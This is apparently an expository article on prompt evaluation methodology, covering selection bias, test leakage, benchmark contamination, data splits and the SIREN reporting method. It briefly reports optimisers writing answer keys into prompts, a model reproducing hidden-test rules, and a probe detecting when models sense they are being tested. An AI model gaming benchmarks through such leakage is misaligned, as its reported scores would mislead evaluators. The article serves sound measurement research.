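Scoring the first and latest instructions on 64 items not used for selection removed the average bias in an optimisation loop's reported gain. Individual estimates of the gain were still off by about 6 points because 64 items is also a small sample.

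### When the effect is small enough to ignore

With a large enough test set, choosing a prompt by its score inflates the score by a negligible amount. ImageNet's validation set has 50,000 images. According to Mania and colleagues, an evaluator could score about 257,000 models on it, all chosen without regard to earlier scores, and still have a 95 percent chance that every measured accuracy was within one percentage point of the true value. Accounting for the similarity between models would allow even more. When other researchers built a new ImageNet test set, accuracy dropped, but they found little or no sign that years of reusing the original set had caused the drop.

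However, the inflation depends on how many items the search used to score its candidates. When a search compares templates on 64 items drawn from a pool of 10,000, the scores have the chance variation of a 64-item sample. Many evaluations have few items, particularly evaluations of agents, where one task can take a long time. *Does Your Generalist Skill Optimizer Really Incentivize Agentic Tasks?* tested three skill optimisers with probe splits of at most 30 tasks. The reported gains for SkillOpt and GEPA on these tasks were 3 to 17 points with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

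The researchers then simulated the optimisers' acceptance rules with candidates identical to the seed, so that any gain had to come from selection. In 56 to 94 percent of the simulations, depending on the run, the simulated gain was at least as large as the reported one. One reason is that each run measured its gain from the lowest of the seed's two or three scores on the probe split. On test tasks, all sixteen skills produced in the study averaged 0.1 points above the seed.

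A small effect can also matter if the difference between two models is smaller. With 10,000 items, choosing the highest-scoring of twenty equally good templates with independent errors would still add 0.9 points, which is enough to reverse the order of two models half a point apart.

If each model gets the same number of templates and the same items, the inflation cancels out of the comparison on average, provided the models have similar accuracy and respond similarly to changes of prompt. Suppose two models both have a true accuracy of 70 percent under each of 20 templates and are tested on 200 items. Switching from one template to another changes whether the answer is correct on 5 percent of items for the first model and 30 percent for the second. Choosing the best template for each model then adds about 2 points to the first model's score and 5 to the second's, so the second appears to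 lead by about 3 points even though the two are equally accurate.

In their work on the reporting method SIREN, Zhang and colleagues gave eleven open models equal tuning budgets on mathematics questions. With DSPy and the smallest budget, the best prompt's score exceeded their reference value by 0.3 points for some models and 3.9 for another. Luck doesn't explain all of that spread. The reference weights every prompt on a model's shortlist nearly equally, so some of the excess may mean that the best prompt really was better than the others.

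Equal tuning also can't help when a paper compares a tuned prompt with an untuned one. Only the tuned prompt was chosen by its score, so the inflation in that score doesn't cancel out.

Trying a few prompts by hand and reporting the best score can also inflate the result. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) points out that the bias doesn't depend on training a model. It occurs whenever researchers compare alternatives on the same labelled data and report the best result. Choosing the best of four equally good phrasings on 200 items would inflate the score by 3.3 points if their errors are independent, or by about 1.6 points if the phrasings disagree on 10 percent of items.

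Repeatedly revising a prompt by hand can involve more selection than a small automatic search. Ten successive decisions to keep or discard a change can carry up to 10 ln 2 (6.9) nats of information, while one choice among 64 templates can carry at most ln 64 (4.2) nats.

The objection is sound if the scores on the reported items had no influence on the choice. This is true of a template frozen before the first test run, and of the median that T0's developers reported across all their templates. It is nearly true if a revision repaired an obvious failure, such as an answer format that had held accuracy at 25 percent when the model could reach 70. The repaired template would have won on almost any sample of items, so luck had little to do with its selection. Even when three templates are equally good, choosing the one that scores highest on 5,000 items inflates the score by only about half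 a point.

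## How test data gets into a template

Test leakage occurs when test items, their answers or scores on them influence the template whose test score an evaluator reports. The simplest form is choosing a template by its score on the reported items. Leakage can also be indirect, as when an author adopts a template that someone else tuned on the same test years earlier. Test data can leak in the same way into extraction rules and grading prompts, since these also help determine the score.

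### Leakage, contamination and ordinary tuning

*Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) uses "leakage" more broadly, for anything in an evaluation that lets a model use information it should not have, including contamination. For work on prompts, it helps to distinguish test leakage, where the problem is in the template, from pretraining contamination, where the model was trained on the test items. Writing a new template without using the test set removes only the leakage.

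*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) shows how severe contamination has become in some recent models. The researchers gave four base models a few solved examples and a test question, then let them keep writing after they had answered. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out other test questions that were not in its input, reproducing 96 percent of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, along with the reference solutions. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9 percent. When the researchers counted every reproduced item as wrong, ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and the model dropped from first place to last. This correction is deliberately harsh, since the model could presumably have solved some of those items anyway. However, no change of prompt would have revealed the contamination.

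Test answers can also leak without passing through the template. *Glasseek* (2026), a paper on search agents, distinguishes external leakage, where an agent with web access finds the answers online during the test, from internal leakage, where the model learned them in training.

Contamination could turn into test leakage if a contaminated model writes prompts for another model. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* asked Kimi K3.1 Pro to list the instructions it had received for 66 programming tasks, and its lists for 34 of them apparently included rules that existed only in the hidden tests. If such a model were used as a prompt optimiser, it could write those rules into a template for a model that had never seen them, even if nobody had given the optimiser a test item.

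Tuning a template on data other than the test items is legitimate, even if the data come from the same benchmark. If an author revises the instruction using the training and probe splits, the test score remains a fair estimate of performance on new items from that source. However, it may be a poor guide to performance on slightly different tasks. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* uses the term "benchmaxxing" for optimising towards a benchmark without seeing its test items. It found that two agents scored 13 and 16 points lower when the requirements or starting code of familiar programming tasks changed.

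### Leakage through scores and through content

Test data can affect a template in two ways. In leakage through scores, the test set influences only which candidate template the evaluator reports, and every candidate could have been written without access to the test items. In leakage through content, the template contains something its author or optimiser learned from the test items, such as an answer or a rule that fits a particular question.

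A search for copied text can detect some content leakage but not leakage through scores, because a template chosen by its test score may be an ordinary instruction. A larger test set reduces the inflation from choosing a template by its test score, but it doesn't help if the prompt contains the answers to the larger set.

*Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* used the optimiser GEPA to improve the prompt of an agent that searches a fixed collection of documents and writes reports with citations. GEPA read 24 training questions and chose prompts by their scores on 24 validation questions. Nearly half the words in the winning prompt belonged to an answer key that paired training questions with their answers and source addresses.

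The researchers ran the winning prompt again on the 24 training questions. If those questions had been the test, this would have been the most direct content leak possible. Yet the reward was only 0.090 higher than with the seed prompt, about the same as the 0.079 gain on 500 questions about unrelated topics. The agent was already finding the right answer 92 percent of the time, the reward depended mostly on citations, and some answers in the key were wrong.

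On the validation questions, the reward rose by 0.202. The answer key can hardly explain this, since the training and validation questions shared no topics. The researchers attribute the excess to choosing among prompts using a small sample and a noisy judge. The score channel therefore inflated this result far more than the answer key did. The opposite can happen when a model doesn't know the answers, as in the hearsay experiment, where the score rose sharply once the optimiser received the test items.

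### Choosing with the test set

Test data can get into a template when an author uses test scores to choose the wording. For example, an author might try "Answer yes or no" and "Reply with yes or no" on the test split and keep whichever scores higher. Authors are most tempted to do this when the candidates score about the same on the probe split. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), two versions of a prompt for checking claims against evidence both scored 16 out of 24 on the development items, then differed by ten items on a held-out set of 120. An evaluator who switched to the better version because of that result would need to test it on new items before reporting its score.

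An automatic optimiser can fit a template to the test set on a much larger scale than a person can, if someone gives it the test set as its scoring set. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026) warns that an optimiser with enough budget and a fixed set of tasks can raise the score on those tasks while performance on other tasks stays the same or gets worse. In its experiments, GEPA produced strong gains on the first set of tasks but weak or negative transfer to new ones.

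**Choosing a method or random seed at the end.** A team can keep the test split out of every search and still leak test data by reporting whichever method scores highest on it, as with the "best-performing prompt" in the HELM study. The same can happen with repeated runs of one optimiser. The three GEPA searches in *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* differed only in their random seed and produced test gains of 0.079, 0.130 and 0.112. Reporting only the 0.130 would have been leakage, but the paper uses the lowest gain as its headline figure and also reports the mean, 0.107.

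**Adjusting the parser or the grading prompt.** Some replies to multiple-choice questions mention two letters, as in "B, although C is also plausible". On the test set, a rule that extracts the first letter gives a score of 71 percent, and one that extracts the last gives 74. If the evaluator keeps the second rule because it scores higher, they have used test data to choose part of the scoring procedure.

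A grading prompt offers more freedom, because small wording changes can make a judge model stricter or more lenient. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, studied judges that check clinical notes for missing facts. Rewording the prompt, like several other common remedies, changed how readily a judge flagged a note but didn't make it usefully better at telling incomplete notes from complete ones. A team that rewords such a prompt while looking at test outputs could therefore lower its system's reported error rate without improving the system or the judge.

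**Inheriting a tuned template.** A team that reuses a popular template unchanged can be influenced by the test set even if nobody on the team has seen a test item. This happens if the template became popular because it scored well on that test set. *FewNLU* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) describes the same problem with training settings. It notes that several papers had avoided tuning by using fixed values, but that those values were "informed by the test set performance from previous evaluations". The risk is much lower for a template that the benchmark's developers published with the data before anyone had run models on it.

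### Carrying test items into the prompt

**Writing rules for failed items.** The person writing the yes-or-no template for short passages reads the test items that the model got wrong. Two of them ask whether a shop is open on a public holiday, and the reference answers treat holidays as Sundays. The writer adds "Treat public holidays as Sundays." The rule contains no test question or answer, and it might help on new items. But the writer knows that it fixes two items in this test set, and a new set of the same size might contain none that it fixes. The test score therefore includes two corrections that the template might not make on new items.

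Test data can enter a template through demonstrations taken from the test set or its near-duplicates. If a solved test item serves as a demonstration and stays in the test set, the model sees that item's answer in every prompt. Most evaluators know to avoid this, but they can more easily overlook different items that share a source. The benchmark of Fox and colleagues has 500 pairs of clinical notes from only 117 consultations, and in 45 cases two pairs concern the same missing fact. A random split of the 500 pairs would probably have put the two on opposite sides in many of these cases, and a demonstration built from one would then have shown the judge which fact to look for in the other. Fox and colleagues avoided this by keeping all pairs from the same consultation on one side.

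Test data can get into a template when a model writes the prompt after reading the evaluation files. *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (Checkervarty, October 2026) openly describes such a step. The activation probes in this study are small classifiers that read a model's internal activations to detect high-stakes situations, harmful replies, and replies that follow the user's instruction. Developers usually train probes on conversations that a language model writes from a prompt, so that prompt affects how well the probe works.

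For six of the fourteen evaluation sets, Claude Opus 5 read the development and evaluation files and wrote five prompts of about 500 words each. Another model generated 600 conversations from each prompt. Checkervarty trained classifiers on those conversations and measured their AUROC on the same evaluation set Claude had read. AUROC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing scores 0.5. On each set, the best of the five prompts matched or beat all the earlier training data.

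This experiment combines both kinds of leakage. The prompts described evaluation items, and the best of the five was chosen by evaluation score. AUROC differed by up to 0.23 between the five prompts on one set. Some of the improvement would probably carry over to new conversations of the same kind, but we can't tell how much from this experiment. The development files came from the same sources as the evaluation files but shared no conversations with them, so giving Claude only the development files would have avoided the content leakage.

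In a milder case from the same study, Checkervarty used knowledge of how the evaluation sets were built to write "detailed" prompts listing the kinds of conversation in them. These prompts raised AUROC for instruction following by 0.14 to 0.18 with three of the four generating models. They are meant to simulate a developer who knows what traffic to expect, which is fair if readers know about it. Checkervarty also reports finding no near-copies of evaluation items in the generated data, but a check for near-copies can't detect that the prompts described the evaluation sets.

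The paper's main question is how many training examples a classifier needs, and the leaked prompts hardly affect the answer. Among prompts that stayed close to an evaluation set, the number of examples needed to reach half of the possible gain varied by at most a factor of about 1.2. The AUROC values from this step deserve less weight.

Models that write prompts can also leak answers into them unintentionally. *Automatically Evolving Prompt Guidelines for Task-Specific Optimization* (2026) found prompts that overlapped heavily with the reference answer even before optimisation began, which didn't happen with well-specified prompts from users. Without a constraint, the optimiser then came to favour guidelines that produced such prompts. The researchers added a filter for overlapping text and certain tell-tale patterns, which they describe as a lightweight defence against surface-level leakage.

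### The true few-shot study

In 2021, Perez and colleagues drew attention to a related problem. Researchers were reporting that language models could learn a task from a handful of examples, often 32 or fewer. Perez and colleagues found that many of these results had relied on far more labelled data to make decisions about the method:

- GPT-3's developers had used validation accuracy to try out phrasings and numbers of demonstrations.
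- The developers of ADAPET, a method that fine-tunes a smaller model with prompts, had used validation examples to choose the prompt, the point at which to stop training, and the share of words to mask during training.
- The developers of CLIP, which matches images to text, had tuned its prompts and label names on ImageNet's 1.28 million training images. They reported a gain of 5 percent from the prompts alone and called the result zero-shot.

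Perez and colleagues called this "tuned" few-shot learning. In "true" few-shot learning, the few examples are the only labelled data available, both for choosing the prompt and for demonstrations. A third setting allows labelled data from many other tasks. They argued that researchers shouldn't compare results across these settings.

They then tested how well one can choose a prompt in the true setting. The main experiment used nine models, from a small version of GPT-2 to the largest GPT-3, on the 41 relations of the LAMA fact benchmark, with five labelled examples each. They compared two standard selection rules. For a prompt P and N labelled examples, cross-validation hides each example in turn and shows the model the others:

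CV(P) = (1/N) Σₖ −log p(yₖ | xₖ, the other N − 1 examples, P)

Minimum description length, or MDL, adds the examples one at a time and scores each prediction before revealing the answer:

MDL(P) = (1/N) Σₖ −log p(yₖ | xₖ, examples 1 to k − 1, P)

Both rules choose the prompt with the lowest value. MDL takes its name from data compression, where the sum of these terms is the length of the code needed to transmit the answers. It therefore favours prompts that work well with few demonstrations. Demonstration order affects the model, so Perez and colleagues averaged both quantities over all 120 orderings of the five examples.

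Prompts chosen by either rule were on average 5 to 7 points less accurate than the best prompt. With the largest GPT-3, cross-validation found the best prompt 21 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for a random pick. For most of the smaller models, the prompt it chose beat the average prompt only about 56 percent of the time. Cross-validation also had a 27 percent chance of lowering accuracy by around 13 percent. More computation didn't help, and results were similar on three classification tasks with only three or four candidate prompts.

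The same pattern held for ADAPET's training settings. The table shows average scores on SuperGLUE, a set of eight language tasks, for 16 combinations of stopping point and masking rate, with 32 training examples.

| How to choose the combination | Average score |
|---|---|
| Worst of the 16 | 69.4 |
| Average of the 16 | 73.9 |
| Cross-validation | 73.0 |
| MDL | 73.4 |
| Best of the 16 | 77.2 |

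ADAPET's published score was 77.3, higher than the earlier methods iPET (76.8) and PET (74.1). With either selection rule, it scored below both, so its published lead may have come from the validation examples.

The comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap because Perez and colleagues identified the "best" prompt or setting by its accuracy on the same items they used to report that accuracy. Someone choosing with a large, separate validation set would have gained less than 5 to 7 points. This doesn't affect the finding that both rules often did no better than a random choice.

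**A paper can understate how much labelled data its method needs without leaking test data.** Suppose a paper uses 32 training examples, picks its prompt with 5,000 labelled validation items, and reports accuracy on a separate test split. The accuracy is a fair estimate for new items, because no test item influenced the prompt. But the claim that the method needs only 32 examples is wrong. It needs 5,032, and should be compared with methods that can train on all of them. CLIP's prompts are an example, since the tuning used training images. The ADAPET scores above involve both understated data and test leakage, because they come from the same validation split that was used to choose the settings.

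### Replies, and what has changed since

Schick and Schütze (2021), in *True Few-Shot Learning with Prompts*, replied that an evaluator doesn't need to find the best prompt. Their method, PET, fine-tunes a separate model with each of several hand-written prompts, uses these models to label unlabelled examples, and trains one final classifier on those examples. On three datasets, with 10 or 100 labelled examples and 23 prompts per task, PET was consistently more accurate than the best single prompt. Four prompts gave nearly the same result as all 23, and adding nonsense prompts did little harm.

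They also entered PET in *RAFT* (2021), a benchmark of eleven practical classification tasks with 50 labelled examples each and no public test labels. PET averaged 69.6, compared with 62.7 for GPT-3 and 73.5 for non-expert humans. About six months later, *Few-Shot Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning is Better and Cheaper than In-Context Learning* (2022) reported 75.8 using the benchmark's own prompts, the first result above the human baseline.

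These results show that good performance is possible without a large validation set, but not that anyone can pick a good prompt from a few examples, because PET avoids picking one and both methods change the model's weights. PET also trained its final classifier on RAFT's test questions without their answers, which the rules allowed. Using those questions to write a template would count as test leakage even without the answers, because it would fit the template to the items used to score it.

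Zheng and colleagues accepted the criticism and looked for a better selection rule. Their rule randomly divides the labelled examples into training and development parts several times and averages the development scores. With 64 labelled examples, the settings it chose averaged 79.0 on the test tasks, compared with 78.7 for cross-validation and 77.0 for MDL. The rules differed more in how well their development scores predicted test scores, with rank correlations of 0.72 for the new rule, 0.44 for cross-validation and 0.37 for MDL. Zheng and colleagues also confirmed that earlier papers had misjudged both the performance of few-shot methods and the gaps between them. In *FLEX*, Bragg, Cohan and colleagues (2021) proposed common rules and a public leaderboard for few-shot evaluation.

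Since then, models have become much better at following plain instructions, and evaluators often use no demonstrations at all. Papers on prompt optimisers now usually state how many labelled items the search used. Small searches can now find real improvements. With 24 training and 24 validation questions, all three searches in *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* improved results on unseen topics.

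The written feedback seems to have made this possible. When the researchers replaced it with a single number, the average change on unseen topics went from a gain of 0.075 to a loss of 0.021, although each figure comes from only two searches. Cross-validation and MDL relied on only a score from a few examples in 2021, and such a score still appears to be a poor guide.

### Hard cases

A strict reading of the definition would forbid all changes after a test run, including some that are harmless. A useful test of whether a change is harmless is whether the evaluator would still have made and kept it if the first score had been high.

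**Correcting a typing error.** If a template says "Answer with only yes or on" and the author notices after the test run, the author may fix the error and rerun, because the correction is obvious and contains nothing about the test items. This is acceptable provided the author keeps the new score even if it is lower. But people may look for mistakes only after a disappointing score. If an evaluator proofreads only the prompts of the models that did badly, those models get a second chance that the others don't. The evaluator can avoid this by checking every template and reporting the scores from before and after any correction.

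**Changing only the output format.** The risk of leakage depends on whether the evaluator rescores the saved replies or generates new ones. Accepting "2" as equivalent to "B" leaves the replies unchanged, and anyone can check the affected items. If the rule is plainly right and applies to every model, the leakage is negligible. Changing the format requested in the prompt produces new replies and can change the answers themselves, for instance by giving the model room to reason. Replacing a format that made most replies unreadable is nearly harmless, but if both formats worked, choosing the one that scored two points higher is ordinary leakage through scores. In either case, any trial-and-error search for a good format should use the probe split.

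Resending the same prompts after an API failure is not leakage, because the decision to rerun depends on a missing reply and not on whether an answer was right. Rerunning wrong answers as well would inflate the score. A model that answers each item correctly 60 percent of the time, independently on each try, would score 84 percent if every wrong answer got one more attempt. A timeout justifies a rerun if a server fault caused it, but if the template leads the model to reason until it runs out of time, the failure is a result of the template and should count.

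A rule written before the test makes such decisions easier to defend. Schick and Schütze restarted a training run if the model got less than half of its own training examples right, or if it gave every item the same label. Neither check uses test answers. On one RAFT task, the model kept giving every item the same label. Schick and Schütze left their submission as it was, because all but one of the 50 training examples had that label, and the model fitted all 50 perfectly.

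## How to separate training, probe and test data

An evaluator can prevent most of these leaks by dividing the labelled items before anyone writes a template. The evaluator has to decide which items must stay together, how many go into each split, and what to do when there are too few for three splits.

### A protocol for 1,000 items

Suppose an evaluator has collected 1,036 of the yes-or-no questions about short passages, with reference answers.

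1. Remove duplicates. Delete exact copies, ignoring case, spacing and punctuation, then search for near-copies, such as two questions that share most of their words. In this example, 1,000 questions about 250 passages remain. If two copies have different reference answers, settle which one is right.
2. Group related items. The four questions about a passage form one group, because a demonstration built from one can give away another. A question also belongs with its translations and rewordings.
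3. Split at random by group: 50 passages (200 questions) for training, 50 (200) for the probe split and 150 (600) for the test. Save the lists of items.
4. Build on the training split. People and optimisers may read these questions, study the failures and use solved items as demonstrations. Settle the extraction rule here too.
5. Choose on the probe split. Score every candidate on the same 200 questions and keep the best.
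6. Freeze the template, the extraction rule, any judge prompt, the model version and its settings. Write down when a rerun is allowed.
7. Score the test split once and report the result, whatever it is.

The evaluator may also run the seed prompt on the test split to show how much tuning changed the score. The evaluator has to decide this before testing. If the seed prompt scores higher, the evaluator reports both scores and keeps the tuned prompt.

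*A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* gives researchers in the social sciences and humanities a similar sequence, called Explore, Select and Evaluate. Its Select stage is stricter, because researchers must fix the list of candidate prompts before scoring any of them on the probe split and may not edit a prompt after seeing those scores. Optimisers such as GEPA and SkillOpt can't follow this rule, because each round of edits starts from the previous round's probe scores, but their test scores can still be fair.

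The guide's example shows why nobody should report a score from the training split. A model rated how specific students' study goals were, and on ten conversations its agreement with the expert ratings was 0.222 (on this scale, 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Its explanations showed that it also gave credit when goals were measurable, which the rubric didn't ask for. After several revisions of the prompt, agreement reached 0.894. Much of that gain is probably real, since the first prompt misdescribed the task, but scores on the conversations used to revise the prompt can't show how much.

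### What happens when related items end up in different splits

Overlap between splits doesn't always inflate a score. Mehta (2026), in *PRISM*, audited the data behind a published activation probe, a classifier that reads a model's internal activations. The probe detects sentences in which a model shows awareness that it is being tested, and its developers reported 95.1 percent test accuracy.

Mehta rebuilt the split from the developers' code and found two faults. The code added an example twice if two annotations marked it as positive, so 194 of the 685 positive test examples also appeared word for word in the training data. Each prompt also had a real and a hypothetical version, which the code assigned to splits independently, so 676 of the 1,370 test examples had their other version in the training data.

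Mehta then trained a much simpler classifier on the same sentences, using only the words they contain. It scored 96.5 percent on the faulty split and 96.0 percent after Mehta removed the duplicates and kept the pairs together. Its most useful words were "test", "hypothetical" and "testing". A classifier that can rely on a few such words gains little from having test sentences in its training data. However, Mehta didn't retrain the published classifier on the corrected split, so the audit doesn't show whether the overlap had inflated that classifier's 95.1 percent score.

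Overlap between training and test data should matter more for prompts that contain solved examples, especially when software picks those examples for each question by similarity. If the training split contains a near-copy of a test question, the software will pick it and put its answer in the prompt.

Mehta also recommends storing a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of every reply, so that scores can't be matched to the wrong replies. In one check, combining the activations from one run with the labels from another run of the same prompts produced a plausible but meaningless result. The hashes exposed the mistake, which none of the statistical checks would have caught.

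### How many items each split needs

For a template with accuracy p on n independent items, the 95 percent margin is approximately

1.96 · √(p(1 − p) / n)

At 70 percent accuracy, the margin of error is 6.4 points either way with 200 items, 3.7 points with 600 and 2.8 points with all 1,000. Halving the margin takes four times as many items.

Related items widen the margin of error. If each group has m items and results within a group have correlation ρ, the variance grows by a factor of about 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With four questions per passage and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 1.9, and the margin on 600 questions rises from 3.7 to about 5 points. To allow for this, the evaluator can compute the interval by repeatedly resampling whole passages. Mehta resampled whole queries, and Fox and colleagues resampled whole consultations in their study of clinical notes.

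Every item in the probe split leaves one fewer for the test. Suppose the evaluator is choosing between two templates that disagree on 20 percent of items, and one is truly 3 points better. After setting aside 200 items for training, the evaluator can divide the other 800 between the probe and test splits in several ways. The table uses the normal approximation and, for simplicity, treats the items as independent.

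| Probe items | Test items | Chance of choosing the better template | Average accuracy lost through wrong choices | 95% margin on the test score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 700 | 75% | 0.8 points | 3.4 points |
| 200 | 600 | 83% | 0.5 points | 3.7 points |
| 400 | 400 | 91% | 0.3 points | 4.5 points |
| 600 | 200 | 95% | 0.2 points | 6.4 points |

Moving from 200 to 400 probe items improves the chosen template's score by about a quarter of a point on average but widens the margin of error by 0.8 points. That gain is too small to justify the lost precision in a benchmark score that readers will compare with others. A larger probe split is more worthwhile when there are dozens of candidates, because a bad one is then more likely to score highest by chance.

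The annotation guide divides the data differently, with 10 to 20 percent for exploring, 40 to 60 percent for selecting and 20 to 30 percent for the final evaluation. With 1,000 items, that leaves 200 to 300 for the test and a margin of error of 5 to 6 percentage points. This split is reasonable for the guide's readers, who want the best labels for a large collection of texts. They need the final score mainly to check whether agreement reaches a target, which the guide tells them to set in advance.

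### Cases where someone held items back

Nori, Lee and colleagues at Microsoft (2023) held some questions back and found no sign of inflated scores. In *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?*, they developed a prompting method called Medprompt for GPT-4 and tested it on nine sets of medical exam questions. For each question, software retrieves the five most similar training questions, along with explanations that GPT-4 wrote for them. GPT-4 then reasons through the question five times, with the answer options in a different order each time, and Medprompt selects the most frequent answer.

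Before developing the Medprompt prompting method, researchers randomly set aside 20 percent of each dataset as an "eyes-off" split and didn't look at it until the end. Medprompt's average accuracy was 90.6 percent on the questions they had worked with and 91.3 percent on the hidden ones. It did better on the hidden questions in six of the nine datasets.

This rules out serious overfitting, but not a small amount. The average seems to count all nine datasets equally, and some of the hidden splits had fewer than 30 questions. Based on a rough calculation from the dataset sizes, the margin of error on the 0.7-point difference is about 2.5 points, so a true drop of a point or two could have gone undetected. The drop expected in theory is smaller than that, because choosing the best of twenty equally good methods on the visible questions would inflate the average by about one point at most.

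Nori and colleagues have stronger evidence from outside medicine. They ran the finished method on eight other exam sets, including law, accounting and nursing, where it beat a plain prompt without examples by an average of 7.3 points, compared with 7.1 points on the medical datasets. If the method had depended on quirks of the medical questions, its gain should have been smaller on the other exams.

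The headline scores for the nine datasets average 90.8 percent, the same as the average for the visible and hidden questions combined, so they appear to include the questions used for development. This made no practical difference here, but it would have been safer to base the headline scores on the hidden questions alone.

OpenAI had used a similar approach eight months before Nori and colleagues, who wrote that they had seen no evidence of one in earlier studies. *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) explains that for most multiple-choice exams, OpenAI obtained two question papers, developed its prompting method on one, and ran the other once for the final score. Splitting by question paper is better than a random split in one respect, because questions that share a passage or diagram stay together.

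OpenAI departed from this procedure for a biology olympiad (USABO) and a self-assessment programme for doctors (MKSAP). It had no second paper for either, so it used the method it had developed on the AP Biology exam and ran each test once. No question from either test influenced the method, so this also kept the test data separate, though the method may have suited those tests less well.

The other departure concerns the AMC 10 and AMC 12 mathematics contests. OpenAI found a bug that limited the length of replies, fixed it and reran the held-out exams. The rerun was legitimate if OpenAI would have made the same fix after a high score. A bigger weakness is that each exam has only 25 questions, so at 70 percent accuracy the margin of error would be about 18 percentage points.

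By contrast, Fox and colleagues used GEPA to improve prompts for judges that look for facts missing from clinical notes, but the gains disappeared on held-out items. They measured how often a judge scored a complete note above the same note with a fact removed. Ties counted as half, so guessing gives 50 percent. They divided their 112 consultations into 45 for learning, 20 for accepting or rejecting candidate prompts (the probe split) and 47 for a single final test.

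The first search aimed to improve a prompt that checks one fact at a time. The winning prompt scored 5.2 points higher than the original on the 20 probe consultations but 2.3 points lower on the 47 test consultations, with an interval from 7.4 points lower to 2.7 points higher. The second search aimed to improve a judge that reads the whole note at once. Its winning prompt met a criterion that Fox and colleagues had set beforehand, but then gained only 0.4 points on the test consultations, where a single run of the original prompt had a noise level of about 6 points.

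The evidence for the 5.2-point gain was weak from the start. On the probe split, the new prompt did better on eight cases and worse on three, and chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven 23 percent of the time. Fox and colleagues therefore say that the final test didn't overturn a real effect, because there had been no clear effect. A significance test on the probe split would have shown this weakness earlier, but it could not have replaced the final test because it doesn't account for the other candidates the search had tried.

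Error rates can also change on new data. In an earlier search in the same study, the winning prompt wrongly flagged 2 of 22 complete notes (9 percent) during development, but made the same mistake in 49 of 224 judgements (22 percent) on new consultations.

These results leave open whether a better prompt was possible. During the searches, the judge model had to answer without extended reasoning, even though the prompt from the earlier search told it to list all the facts and check each one. When Fox and colleagues allowed extended reasoning with that prompt, the score on the held-out notes rose from 54.6 to 66.9 percent. A test split can show that a gain isn't real under the settings used, but it can't show whether those settings limited the search.

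No optimiser had seen the 47 test consultations, but the researchers had seen ten of them during pilot work on another of their detectors. This affects the evidence for that detector more than the results of the GEPA searches, but it is easy to overlook when a team describes its test data as unseen.

### When there are too few items for three splits

Dividing 150 labelled items into three sets of 50 would leave a margin of error of nearly 13 points on the test score. Repeated splits use the data more efficiently because each item helps to choose a template in some rounds and to measure the chosen template in others, but never both in the same round.

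The evaluator might set aside 30 items for writing and piloting, and use them to draw up a final shortlist of eight templates. Every template then runs once on the other 120 items, which takes 960 model calls. From there on, the procedure is arithmetic on the saved results:

1. Divide the 120 items into two random halves.
2. Find the template with the highest score on the first half.
3. Record that template's score on the second half.
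4. Repeat with new random halves, for example 100 times, and average the recorded scores.

The average of the 100 recorded scores estimates how well a template chosen on 60 items will do on new ones. The evaluator can then choose the final template using all 120 items, so the estimate will usually be slightly low for that template. The scores are not independent, because they all come from the same 120 items. To get a valid confidence interval, the evaluator has to resample the items and repeat the whole calculation each time.

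Zhang and colleagues compared single and repeated splits on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam questions. Scores from a single split were off by 1.3 points on average, and scores averaged over ten splits were off by 0.6 points. Repeating the split therefore removes much of the luck of a single split, but it can't make up for a shortlist that someone wrote after studying the same 120 items.

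**Nested cross-validation** is the usual method for small datasets in machine learning. It divides the data into several parts, or folds, and holds out each one in turn. The researcher trains and tunes a model on the remaining folds, using an inner round of cross-validation to choose the settings, then scores it on the held-out fold. Each round produces a different model, and the average score shows how well the whole procedure works.

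According to the annotation guide, cross-validation helps less with prompts. The language model stays the same in every round, so if its output isn't random, a given prompt produces the same answer to an item whichever fold the item is in. Cross-validating one fixed prompt therefore gives the same average as scoring it on all the items.

But this applies only to evaluating a fixed prompt. If the evaluator also chooses between prompts, it still helps to choose on some folds and score on the remaining one, as repeated splits do. If an optimiser writes the prompts, each round can produce a different one, so full nested cross-validation serves its usual purpose again. It also takes much more computation, because the whole search has to run again for every fold. With five folds and four random seeds, Zhang and colleagues needed 20 complete searches for one model on one subject.

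### SIREN

SIREN, the reporting method developed by Zhang and colleagues, avoids rerunning the search. It starts when the search has finished and left a fixed shortlist of templates, and it needs a pool of labelled items that the search never used. Like the procedure above, it repeatedly splits the pool into a scoring part and a held-out part. The difference is that SIREN gives every template a weight instead of picking the top scorer. A template with score sₖ on the scoring part gets the weight

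wₖ = exp(sₖ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/τ)

For each split, SIREN computes a weighted sum of the templates' held-out scores, then averages these sums over all the splits (ten in the main experiments). The setting τ controls how strongly the weights favour the best template. To compute the interval, SIREN randomly reweights the items 2,000 times and tracks how each item affects both the held-out scores and the template weights.

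The smooth weights make confidence intervals more reliable when two templates are nearly tied. A few items can then change which template wins, and ordinary intervals don't account for that. In a simulation with near-ties, 95 percent confidence intervals contained the true value only 89.8 percent of the time when the method picked a single winner, but at least 93.7 percent of the time when it used smooth weights.

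The main experiments tested eleven open models on mathematics and law questions, with two types of search and four budgets, making 176 combinations. Zhang and colleagues compared two reported scores, the winner's score on the whole pool and SIREN's estimate, with a reference value. The table gives each score's average difference from the reference, in points, and how often the score correctly indicated whether tuning had improved on the untuned default.

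| | Winner's score minus reference | SIREN minus reference | Winner on the correct side | SIREN on the correct side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, random search | +3.1 | 0.0 | 21 of 44 | 42 of 44 |
| Mathematics, DSPy | +1.4 | −0.1 | 33 of 44 | 43 of 44 |
| Law, random search | +1.9 | +0.1 | 15 of 44 | 42 of 44 |
| Law, DSPy | +1.0 | −0.2 | 40 of 44 | 40 of 44 |

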